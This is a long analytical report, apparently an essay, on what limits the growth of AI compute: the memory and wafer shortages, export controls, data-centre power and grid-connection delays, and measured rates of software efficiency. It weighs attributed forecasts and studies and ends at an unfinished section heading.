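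Manufacturers can convert production lines from ordinary computer memory to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but each new generation of HBM needs larger dies and more layers of wiring. Samsung's head of memory sales, Jaejoong Kim, says this physically limits supply.

The memory shortage has pushed up prices. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports that SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 328% higher than a year before. Since no memory maker can quadruple its output in a year, most of the increase must come from higher prices and a shift to more expensive products. Phone buyers are paying more too, and Samsung expects worldwide phone shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026.

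Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027 and leading-edge wafers to become a more serious constraint over the next few years. So far, AI chip designers have obtained more wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers. That will get harder as Nvidia's Rubin and other new chips move to the 3-nanometre process and AI takes a larger share of it.

### Will the memory shortage last until 2030?

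SK Hynix expects demand for memory chips to exceed supply through 2030 because the newest processes are difficult and plants take a long time to build, according to TechRadar's *Supply shortage to persist through 2030*. One of SK Hynix's new plants, which will cost $13 billion, will not open until 2030. The company expects the shortage to be at its worst in 2027, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027*. Samsung also expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026, and to continue into 2028.

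Both companies gain when customers believe them. Buyers who expect years of scarcity are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices, and investors who expect it are more willing to hold the shares. SK Hynix made its forecast while announcing record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, expects memory prices to stabilise in mid-to-late 2027 and fall in 2028 (Tom's Hardware, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). In its more pessimistic scenario for memory makers, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027. Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and the market to shrink in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*).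 Both firms sell market analysis, so they have less to gain from high memory prices than the manufacturers do. Jason Chen, head of the computer maker Acer, says memory makers exaggerate the shortage to protect their margins, but Acer buys memory and would benefit if prices fell.

SK Hynix's forecast of a peak in 2027 is consistent with TrendForce's view that the market will start to ease late that year. The forecasts disagree mainly about 2028 to 2030, when plants now under construction will be in production.

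Companies' spending is better evidence than their forecasts. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including ASML's machines, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected plenty of memory soon. Samsung is raising its investment by 62% to $63 billion in 2026, according to Новини.LIVE's *Samsung предупредила о еще большем дефиците памяти в 2027 году*. This kind of spending could also end the shortage. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, describes investors' fears that supply will exceed demand, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the same risk.

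Lower memory prices wouldn't necessarily mean more compute for AI research. TrendForce's forecast covers memory in general and is based partly on weak demand. If people buy fewer phones, manufacturers can use the freed production lines for HBM, and AI chip output can rise. But if prices fall because data centres order less, the shortage ends with fewer AI chips in use than if orders had held up.

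The evidence supports a tight memory market in 2027 and some easing from 2028. SK Hynix's forecast that the shortage will last until 2030 is much less certain. Even if that forecast is right, memory supply will keep growing during the shortage. Micron estimates that the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, as memory became the scarcest part.

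### Taking wafers from phones and computers

AI chips used about 12% of leading-edge wafers in 2025, so their makers can still take many wafers from other products. The same production lines often make both AI chips and other products, and AI chips bring in more money. A worked example shows roughly how long this shift can continue.

Suppose that AI can take up to 80% of the wafers, with the rest going to products whose makers will pay as much. That allows a 6.7-fold increase in AI's share. Suppose also that the compute added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold. How long the wafers last then depends on two rates that nobody knows well:

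- Compute per wafer could grow 1.6-fold a year, the trend in performance per chip. That is probably too high, because newer chips often use more silicon. A more cautious figure is 1.3-fold, which is roughly how fast performance per dollar improves.
- New plants could increase the total number of wafers by 10% or 20% a year. Both of these figures are assumptions.

If compute per wafer grows 1.6-fold a year, increasing AI compute 2.5-fold a year requires 2.5 ÷ 1.6 = 1.56 times as many wafers each year. If total wafer production grows 10% a year, AI's share of wafers grows by a factor of 1.56 ÷ 1.1 = 1.42 a year and reaches 80% after about 5.4 years. After that, AI compute can grow only as fast as total wafer production times compute per wafer, or 1.1 × 1.6 = 1.76-fold a year.

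| Growth in compute per wafer | Growth in total wafers | Years until AI has 80% of wafers, from 2025 | Yearly growth in chip output after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 10% | 5.4 | 1.76-fold |
| 1.6-fold | 20% | 7.2 | 1.92-fold |
| 1.3-fold | 10% | 3.4 | 1.43-fold |
| 1.3-fold | 20% | 4.0 | 1.56-fold |

In these examples, taking wafers from other products sustains the current growth of 2.5-fold a year until some time between 2028 and 2032. Growth then continues much more slowly, at between 1.4- and 1.9-fold a year. Over five years, the current rate would multiply yearly output about 100 times, compared with 6 to 26 times at the lower rates.

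The transition could come much sooner for the newest chips. The 12% covers all processes from 3 to 5 nanometres, and AI's share of 3-nanometre wafers alone may rise far above that as chips like Rubin move to that process. If AI already used 60% of those wafers, its share would reach 80% within a year under the assumptions in the first row. Designers could still use older processes, but they would get less compute from each wafer.

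The example also assumes there is enough memory for the extra wafers. Until memory supply catches up, taking more wafers from phones would leave AI companies with processors they can't turn into finished chips.

### New suppliers, older chips and custom chips

TSMC has some competition from Samsung. Large American AI companies have chosen Samsung's 4-nanometre process, and Samsung planned to start mass production at 2 nanometres for major customers in the second half of 2026. TSMC is also building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. These plants can relieve a shortage of wafers, but they need machines from ASML, and the chips they make need HBM from the same three suppliers. China's Huawei uses a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

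Companies could also keep their chips longer, but this adds little while chip deliveries are growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the largest models trained on a leading chip typically stop appearing 3.9 years after the chip's release, though older chips can still run AI researchers or small experiments. When yearly additions grow 2.5-fold each year, chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of everything delivered. If growth slowed to 1.4-fold a year, that share would rise to about a quarter, and longer lifetimes would matter much more.

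Custom chips, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, give their owners more compute per dollar. According to Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, a TPU v6e provided about 5.9 times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and a Trainium2 about 4.4 times as much. Part of the difference is that the prices for Google's chips are what Google pays its suppliers, whereas Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit.

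Manufacturing capacity and memory are scarcer than money. Custom chips are mostly made in the same TSMC plants as Nvidia's and use the same memory, and the TPU v7 needs a lot of it. They can raise the world's total compute only if they get more compute out of each wafer and each stack of memory. A lower price alone does not achieve this, but better designs, perhaps developed with AI's help, might.

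### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips, HBM and manufacturing equipment to China. As long as chips are scarce, the restrictions mainly affect who gets them, since other buyers are waiting for whatever China can't have. Of the AI compute sold since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new restrictions effectively closed that market. Demand from American chip designers grew rapidly at the same time, and by the second half of 2025 they were buying almost all of the supply.

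The controls have also reduced total supply somewhat. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's computing power. If Nvidia had made H100s instead of the 274,000 H20s it sold in the third quarter of 2024, it would have sold about 28% more computing power that quarter. Restrictions on equipment also make it harder for Chinese companies to build their own leading-edge plants.

Smuggling shifts some compute back to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's compute but only around 4% of the world's. Epoch AI also finds that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips reaching China through Malaysia.

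In late 2026 the United States began requiring export licences for Nvidia-powered servers going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and Nvidia told the companies that build them to stop shipments there. If buyers elsewhere take these servers, the worldwide total stays the same. In TrendForce's pessimistic scenario, stricter controls could reduce overall orders for AI servers, which would give memory makers a reason to build fewer plants.

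## Electricity supply and data-centre construction

AI chips need a building, cooling and electricity before they can be used for research. In 2024, Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first physical supply to limit AI. Its paper *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined how large a single training run could become by the end of the decade if the largest runs kept growing about fourfold a year. It considered constraints from power, chips, training data and latency. Latency matters because many steps of a training run must happen one after another, and each takes a minimum time.

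| Constraint | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest possible training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

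Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power supply to limit training runs first, followed by chip manufacturing.

The power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, including its share of the networking and cooling, so the whole run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW. One campus might supply 2–5 GW, and the best-supplied American company might reach 8 GW by linking several sites.

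Epoch AI found in a later white paper with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body, that the power needed for the largest training runs had grown 2.2-fold a year and passed 100 megawatts. The paper forecasts that the largest runs will need 4–16 GW in 2030. It predicts that training runs will stop getting much longer, because a company that trains for a year finishes with outdated methods. Shorter runs need more power at once. The paper also gives more than 50 GW of AI capacity in the United States as plausible by 2030, compared with about 30 GW in the 2024 study. It doesn't model supply in detail, so its figures don't show that utilities can deliver this power.

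Since 2024, memory has become the scarcest part of an AI chip, and developers have built large AI sites faster than many expected. Chips have so far been at least as scarce as power, though power may still become the tighter limit before 2030.

Power shortages also affect large training runs more than work that can be spread across many sites. According to Epoch AI and EPRI, AI companies divide their power roughly equally between training, experiments and running models. A large training run needs gigawatts at one site or at a few well-connected ones. AI systems that do research can run wherever a data centre has spare power, and many of their experiments are small enough to do the same.

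### From fuel to chip

In a gas power plant, a turbine drives a generator that produces electricity at 13,000–19,000 volts. Transformers raise the voltage for transmission over long distances and lower it again near the data centre. Inside the site, electricity typically travels at 34,500 volts and enters the data hall at 480 volts. Power supplies in the servers then convert it to the low-voltage direct current that chips use.

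Data centres lose some electricity at every step and use some for cooling. Power usage effectiveness is the power a site uses divided by the power its computers use. Epoch AI uses a ratio of 1.2 for AI data centres, so a sixth of the electricity never reaches the computers. The ratio is higher in hot, humid places because machines must chill the air or water.

The delays come from building and connecting the equipment. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* gives most of the American figures below. The figures for transmission and buildings come from Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, which summarises research by the International Energy Agency (IEA).

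| Step | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Gas power plant | 40–42 months to build, plus a wait for the turbine |
| Gas turbine | four to seven years on the waiting list |
| Solar farm with batteries | about two years, including permits |
| Transmission line | three to five times as long as a renewable power plant, which takes one to five years |
| Grid connection | two and a half to five years, longer in some regions |
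| Transformers and circuit breakers | often several years |
| Large data centre, with cooling | roughly one to five years |

Many of these steps can overlap, so the slowest one largely determines the opening date. For example, a developer can put up the building while a manufacturer makes the transformer. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) includes turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines on the same timeline of bottlenecks as memory and advanced packaging. The timeline covers about six years, so a company that wants more computing power in 2030 has to order most of these things before 2028.

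### Enough energy, too few connections

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, puts the 2030 figure at 1,000 TWh in a scenario based on governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

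According to the *Outlook*, data centres of all kinds have about 120 GW of capacity today, and the IEA expects another 120 GW by 2030, three-quarters of it for AI. Satellite images show 93 large sites built for AI, whose combined capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and will reach about 50 GW when they are complete. The 17 GW is the IEA's estimate of what the sites could support, so they may be using less.

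If 240 GW of data centres use 1,000 TWh a year, they draw 114 GW on average, a little under half their capacity. Operators often request a larger connection than they need at first and add servers over time. Since grids must be ready for the peak, the people who build connections must plan for about twice the average power implied by a forecast in terawatt-hours.

The world as a whole has little trouble generating enough energy for data centres, which use a small share of its electricity. According to the IEA, stock prices since the launch of ChatGPT give no sign that investors expect AI to lift the energy sector in general. But shares in companies that make turbines and electrical equipment have become more closely tied to AI, as one would expect if equipment is scarcer than fuel.

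More than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The queue includes both new supply, such as solar farms and batteries, and new demand, such as data centres. The IEA estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could connect up to 1,600 GW of these projects in the near term, before grid companies build all the lines they plan.

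The shortage is worst where data centres cluster. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data-centre capacity than the grid can support at its peak, although the IEA doesn't expect them to build all of it. A company that is refused a connection in Virginia can look elsewhere, but it loses time and still needs a connection at the new site.

### What a year of waiting costs

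Companies pay a lot to avoid that wait. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, a study from November 2026, Alex Newkirk of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues calculate how much it is worth to them. They compare four ways of powering a data centre that trains AI models:

- a grid connection
- a gas plant on the site, with diesel generators as backup
- solar panels and batteries that supply alternating current, as the grid does
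- solar panels and batteries that supply direct current, which chips use anyway

The last three systems have no connection to the grid. For each of 4,317 locations in the continental United States, the model simulates a data centre's electricity needs hour by hour, including cooling in the local climate. It then searches for the cheapest version of each off-grid system that can meet the full load at least 99% of the time. The main results are for a site with 100,000 H100s and a peak demand of 131 megawatts.

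The study then adds the value of the computing that a company loses while it waits:

speed-adjusted cost = (building costs + running costs + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

Future costs and deliveries count for 7% less with each year of delay. The cost of lost computing is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they stand idle and by $2.40, the hourly rent for an H100. Newkirk and colleagues reason that a company with chips it can't use could rent them to someone else at that price.

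A chip that rents for $2.40 an hour and uses 1.31 kilowatts earns about $1.83 per kilowatt-hour, much more than the electricity costs. In West Texas, the direct-current solar system supplies power for 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, while industrial users in East Texas pay under 6 cents for grid power. If the 100,000-chip site ran at full power all year, solar power would cost about $240 million more per year than grid power. A year's delay would cost $2.1 billion in lost computing, enough to cover the extra cost of solar power for almost nine years.

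The grid is generally cheapest before counting delays. When the study includes delays, direct-current solar with batteries is cheapest in 85% of locations, because it takes about two years to build. The grid is cheapest in the other 15%, mostly places with little sun, cheap power or quick connections. Gas is almost never cheapest if a gas plant takes four years. If it takes three, gas is cheapest in 35% of locations, solar in about 55% and the grid in 9%.

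The result holds even if an hour on a chip is worth much less than $2.40. In the median location, solar beats the grid as long as that hour is worth more than $1.61. Solar costs depend heavily on the weather, because the batteries must last through the longest cloudy spell. Solar power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at a site in western Colorado and 61 cents at one in foggy northern California, though the two sites get nearly the same yearly sunshine.

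The model favours solar by assuming that land is easy to acquire, though a large site needs hundreds or thousands of acres. It also assumes a mature market for direct-current equipment, some of which isn't yet sold commercially. The connection times come from power plants that joined the grid, and data centres may wait more or less time. But the study leaves out the cost of grid upgrades for large customers, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is.

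The value of lost computing also depends on whether the company has chips to install. A company that can't get chips for its new building loses no computing when the power arrives late, and one that can install its chips at another site loses only the difference in value between using them at the two sites. The calculation explains why companies that already have chips will pay almost any price for electricity, but it can't show that electricity is scarcer than chips, because it assumes the chips are available.

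### Gas turbines and on-site power

Many American developers have chosen gas instead of solar, and orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. As of August 2026, the IEA counted about 180 GW of planned gas plants linked to American data centres, according to *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish news report by TRT Haber on the *Outlook*. That is almost as much as the capacity of all the gas plants in the European Union.

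Most of these plants are unlikely to open by 2030. Their 180 GW is 1.5 times what the IEA expects all the world's data centres to add by then. In its earlier analysis, the IEA expected on-site gas to power 15–27 GW of data centres worldwide by 2030. It found that developers had cleared land or begun construction at only about a fifth of on-site gas projects in the United States. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* attributes the slow start to technical and financial obstacles.

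AI servers can change their power use by more than half of their maximum within a second. An off-grid gas plant must absorb these swings and keep running when a turbine fails. The IEA estimates that such a plant needs 30–70% more capacity than the data centre it serves, so a 1 GW site needs turbines for 1.3–1.7 GW. Turbines are scarce, so building off-grid plants can make the shortage worse. Companies have tried using jet engines instead, but the turbine blades for these are also in short supply.

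Batteries can smooth the swings, and the IEA expects data centres to install 20–25 GW of them by 2030. Data-centre companies also have conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, but these reactors are unlikely to arrive in time to relieve a shortage in the next few years.

### Flexible demand

A data centre that can reduce its consumption at busy times needs less grid capacity. The IEA recommends faster connections for companies that accept such cuts. A 0.25% annual reduction, the figure in Ostrovsky's estimate, is equivalent to switching a site off completely for 22 hours a year. Connecting even one month earlier would give a company about 730 more hours of operation, more than it would lose to these cuts in 30 years.

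AI research can adapt to temporary power cuts better than most uses of computing. Customers expect an answer within seconds, but an experiment can usually wait until evening or move to another site. Large training runs are harder to interrupt because thousands of chips must work in sync, though they can resume from saved copies of the model. Batteries make the cuts easier to manage by giving operators hours to prepare.

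In Texas, the limit has come from regulators as well as equipment. The state paused approvals in August 2026, after developers planned more data centres than its grid could serve. East Texas is one of the few places where Newkirk and colleagues found a grid connection to be the best choice, because power there is cheap and the wait is typically three years. If the pause delays a site whose 100,000 chips can't be used elsewhere, each month of delay costs about $175 million in lost computing. The pause makes connections scarcer without reducing the energy available, since Texas has as much gas and sunshine as before.

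### More computation per watt

Computing power can grow faster than electricity use because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI finds that efficiency has improved by 40% a year for leading AI chips and 26% a year for a broader set. These rates multiply with growth in power:

growth in compute = growth in power × growth in computation per watt

The formula fits the history of large training runs fairly well. Power grew 2.2-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, so computing speed grew about 3.1-fold. Runs also became 26–50% longer each year, so total computation should have grown 3.9- to 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI measured four- to fivefold annual growth.

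The IEA expects electricity use in AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year.

| Improvement in computation per watt | Growth in power, 2025–2030 | Growth in efficiency, 2025–2030 | Growth in compute, 2025–2030 | Growth in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3-fold | none | 3-fold | 1.25-fold |
| 26% a year | 3-fold | 3.2-fold | 9.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
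| 40% a year | 3-fold | 5.4-fold | 16-fold | 1.7-fold |

If efficiency keeps improving at the trend for leading chips, three times as much electricity would support 16 times as much computing. Compute would still grow far more slowly than in 2025, when the world's stock of AI chips tripled. If the IEA's electricity projection is right, the current pace can't last until 2030 unless efficiency improves faster than it has so far.

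AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 while the stock of AI chips tripled, which suggests that computing power per unit of electricity roughly doubled. But the two figures aren't fully comparable. Chips delivered in December count towards the stock but used almost no electricity that year, some delivered chips may have been waiting for a power connection, and other AI chips run in ordinary data centres.

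The table also assumes that companies replace old chips with new ones. Suppose a company has 1 GW of chips from 2025 and adds 1 GW of new chips in 2030, each 5.4 times as efficient. Its computing power rises 6.4-fold if it keeps the old chips and 10.8-fold if it replaces those with new ones too. A company that can't get more power therefore has a good reason to retire working chips early and buy new ones, which makes chips scarcer.

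Efficiency matters most for training and experiments, since running AI researchers takes so little power.

### Whether chips or power will run short first

Asianet Newsable quotes the IEA as saying, "Bottlenecks particularly affect the supply of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment". The IEA adds that these shortages have lowered its forecast for electricity use. Tom's Hardware introduces its article on the *Outlook* with the claim that the real bottleneck "isn't AI chips, but power grids", but the IEA does not rank the bottlenecks in the quoted passage. If more memory were available, data centres would use more power than the IEA expects, so electricity cannot already be the only limit.

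Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, estimates that by 2028 American data centres will lack about a third of the power their chips need. Gas projects that have not been started and reports of idle equipment make a shortfall of this kind believable. But any estimate of how much power chips will need depends on how many chips manufacturers can deliver.

A rough calculation shows when power could become the tighter limit. Suppose that deliveries of AI chips keep growing 2.5-fold a year, from about 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026. An H100 needs 1.31 kilowatts in Newkirk and colleagues' model. If we treat it as a chip from 2023 and apply Epoch AI's two efficiency trends, the new chips need this much power:

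| Year | New H100-equivalents | Power for each | New power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25 million | 0.48–0.65 kilowatts | 12–16 GW |
| 2027 | 62 million | 0.34–0.52 kilowatts | 21–32 GW |
| 2028 | 155 million | 0.24–0.41 kilowatts | 38–64 GW |

The IEA expects about 90 GW of new AI capacity by 2030, or roughly 22 GW a year. That is enough to power the chips delivered in 2026 and perhaps those delivered in 2027. In 2028, 40% to 65% of the new chips would be without power unless companies switched off old ones.

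The comparison probably overstates the shortage. The IEA's forecast already accounts for scarce memory and packaging, so grids might supply more than 22 GW a year if more chips arrived. Growth in chip deliveries may also slow, perhaps to 1.4- to 1.9-fold a year, once AI has taken most of the wafers from phones and computers. If that happened in 2028, the new chips would need 21–49 GW, and the power supply would keep up at the low end of that range.

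The long-term contracts for memory suggest that chips are scarcer than power for now, because buyers would have little reason to sign them if they expected the chips to sit unused for lack of power. The IEA also expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Individual companies can still have more chips than power, particularly if they planned a site around a grid connection that came late.

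Companies also try to order chips and power in matching amounts, so neither tends to exceed the other by much for long. A firm that expects its grid connection in 2029 has no reason to buy chips for 2027. A power shortage can therefore reduce chip orders without leaving many chips idle, and a memory shortage can likewise reduce orders for electrical transformers.

Memory will most likely remain the main physical limit through 2027, with power close behind and already the tighter limit in some places. From 2028, power could become the main limit, especially in the United States. More spending can relieve part of the power shortage. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a large training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, and that gas or solar plants could expand supply within three to five years of a decision to build them. Companies that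 made that decision in 2025 could have the power by 2028–2030.

A power shortage of the size Morgan Stanley predicts would also delay AI research only modestly. Losing a third of its compute would set a company back by about five months if compute were growing 2.5-fold a year, or about nine months if it were growing 1.7-fold. The company could make up the loss on the chips it can power if its software became 1.5 times as efficient.

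## How fast software makes the same hardware do more

The central estimate of recent progress is that software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a company that lost a third of its compute would wait about five months for software to become 1.5 times as efficient, which would make up for the loss. The true rate could be much lower or higher. Published estimates range from less than 1.1-fold to more than sixfold a year, partly because some measure efficiency in creating a model and others measure efficiency in running one.

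### Efficiency in training and in running a model

Inference efficiency is how much work of a given quality a finished model does per unit of compute. Researchers measure its growth by picking a test score and comparing how much compute the most efficient models needed to reach it in different years. If reaching the score took 100 units of compute last year and takes 40 now, inference efficiency has risen 2.5-fold. The same chips can then run 2.5 times as many AI researchers of that ability.

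Training efficiency refers to how much compute it takes to train a model of a given ability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from a new training method as a function of scale. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C ÷ f(C), where f(C) is the gain. The gain can therefore be larger for large training runs than for small ones.

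Chan and colleagues explain that better training methods give a company a more capable system for the same compute, rather than more copies of the old one. Such methods therefore don't directly increase the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run. In their model, Chan and colleagues count the gain as if it added researchers in proportion, but they call this assumption potentially questionable.

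Companies can use some of their training compute to make models that need less compute to run. They can train a small model on far more data than usual, or train it to imitate a larger one (distillation). Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute reduces the compute needed to run a model about tenfold. At that rate, making training methods 2.7 times as efficient would reduce running compute by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7.

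Researchers often give yearly growth in log points, the natural logarithm of the growth factor. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is 0.92 log points. Log points are convenient because they can be added across years instead of multiplied, so two years at that rate make 1.84 log points, or 6.3-fold growth.

### Where the gains come from

The simplest way to save compute is to use a smaller model that performs as well. Halving the number of weights in use halves the arithmetic.

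A sparse model, or mixture of experts, has many weights but uses only some of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier studies that this design halves the compute needed for training. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of what models cost to run, finds that sparse models are usually the cheapest way to get high scores on a science test, while ordinary models are cheaper for low scores. Sparse models tend to be newer, so some of their advantage may come from other improvements.

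Lower numerical precision makes chips faster and reduces the amount of data they must move. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding that specialised chip features such as low-precision arithmetic increased computing power per dollar by up to ten times. This gain comes partly from hardware, because a chip must support the lower-precision format.

Caching also saves compute by reusing stored results for text that a model has already read. In the prices that *The Price of Progress* uses, cached tokens cost about a tenth as much as ordinary ones. They hardly affect the cost of answering separate science questions, but they make up a significant part of the cost when agents fix software.

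Better training data also helps, though nobody knows by how much. One team claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for its new dataset, but in its own comparison most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, may improve efficiency by another factor of 1.7.

The gains from separate software improvements don't simply multiply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform as well. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing an older design, gives a 21.7-fold improvement in compute efficiency, but all the changes together produced a 7.9-fold improvement.

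Some improvements also don't show up in a count of arithmetic operations. FlashAttention, a way of organising a model's calculations, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. Other changes reduce the need for training compute but increase the compute used for each answer. By one estimate, the shift to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, improved ability as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

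### Measured rates for training

The best-known historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a reduction of about 2.7-fold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that the total may be about ten times too high, because models with better methods also tended to use more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

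Image recognition improved at a similar rate. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, which is a 2.5-fold reduction each year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months.

A newer method gives a much faster rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using this formula:

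score = S(slope × (model's ability − test's difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope shows how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Because many models took several of the same tests, the method can compare even models that have no tests in common.

The best models gained 0.55 units of ability a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. According to Tadepalli, this analysis attributes 0.30 units a year to software and 0.27 to growing compute. Chan and colleagues report the software part as a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months, or 6.3-fold a year. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If 4.5-fold growth in training compute produces 0.27 units, then producing 0.30 units would take about 5.3-fold growth.

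### Measured rates for running models

*The Price of Progress* estimates inference efficiency from prices. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens that models used on each test by the lowest available price per token, using saved web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

log(price of running the test) = a + b × (transformed score) + c × time

The coefficient *c* measures how fast the price of a fixed score falls. To estimate how much of that fall came from software, Gundlach and colleagues used only open models. Anyone can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the computing. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware became about 1.43 times cheaper each year, which leaves 4.6 ÷ 1.43 = 3.2-fold for software, or 1.17 log points. On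 a competition mathematics test, the software gain was almost the same, at 3.3-fold.

The science result is based on 35 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 1.5- to 6.8-fold. It also depends on which models are included. Gundlach and colleagues left out every model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, because sensible buyers wouldn't choose it. If they include all open models, efficiency on the science test falls to 0.85 times its previous level each year, while the software gain on the mathematics test is still 1.9-fold. Leaving out the beaten models is reasonable because a company running AI researchers would choose the best models available, but it also removes many of the attempts that failed to improve anything.

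Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a slower decline. He matched 21,024 posted prices with a scale of ability and estimated that the price of a given level of ability fell by 0.51 log points a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%, between January 2025 and July 2026. Companies seldom cut the price of an existing model, so almost all of the decline came from new models that offered more ability for a similar price. Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025.

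In the first seven months of 2026, Zhu's index didn't fall. Software progress may have slowed, but the prices in the index also include the cost of chips and the sellers' profits. Memory became much more expensive in the same period, which may have hidden further gains from software. The index also covers the whole market instead of only the cheapest models at each level. It is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Under two of Zhu's statistical methods, removing six tests whose answers may have leaked into training data lowers the yearly rate by 0.40 to 0.51 log points.

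Tadepalli combines four estimates of software efficiency. He gives half the weight to the science-test result from *The Price of Progress*, because it measures the cost of running models, and a sixth to each of three training estimates:

½ × 1.17 + ⅙ × (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09) = 0.92 log points a year

He uses a range of 0.42 to 2.02 log points, or 1.5- to 7.5-fold a year. The 0.09 figure comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and counts only improvements that help equally at every scale. If it were left out and the other weights were increased in proportion, the average would be 1.08 log points, or about threefold a year.

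| Estimate | What it measures | Log points a year | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | training efficiency | 1.85 | 6.3-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | training efficiency | 0.99 | 2.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | training efficiency, image recognition | 0.92 | 2.5-fold |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, all gains | training efficiency | 0.74 | 2.1-fold |
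| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, gains equal at every scale | training efficiency | 0.09 | 1.09-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | inference efficiency, science test | 1.17 | 3.2-fold |
| Zhu | ability per dollar, including hardware and profit | 0.51 | 1.7-fold |
| Tadepalli | weighted average of four estimates | 0.92 | 2.5-fold |

### Why the estimates differ so much

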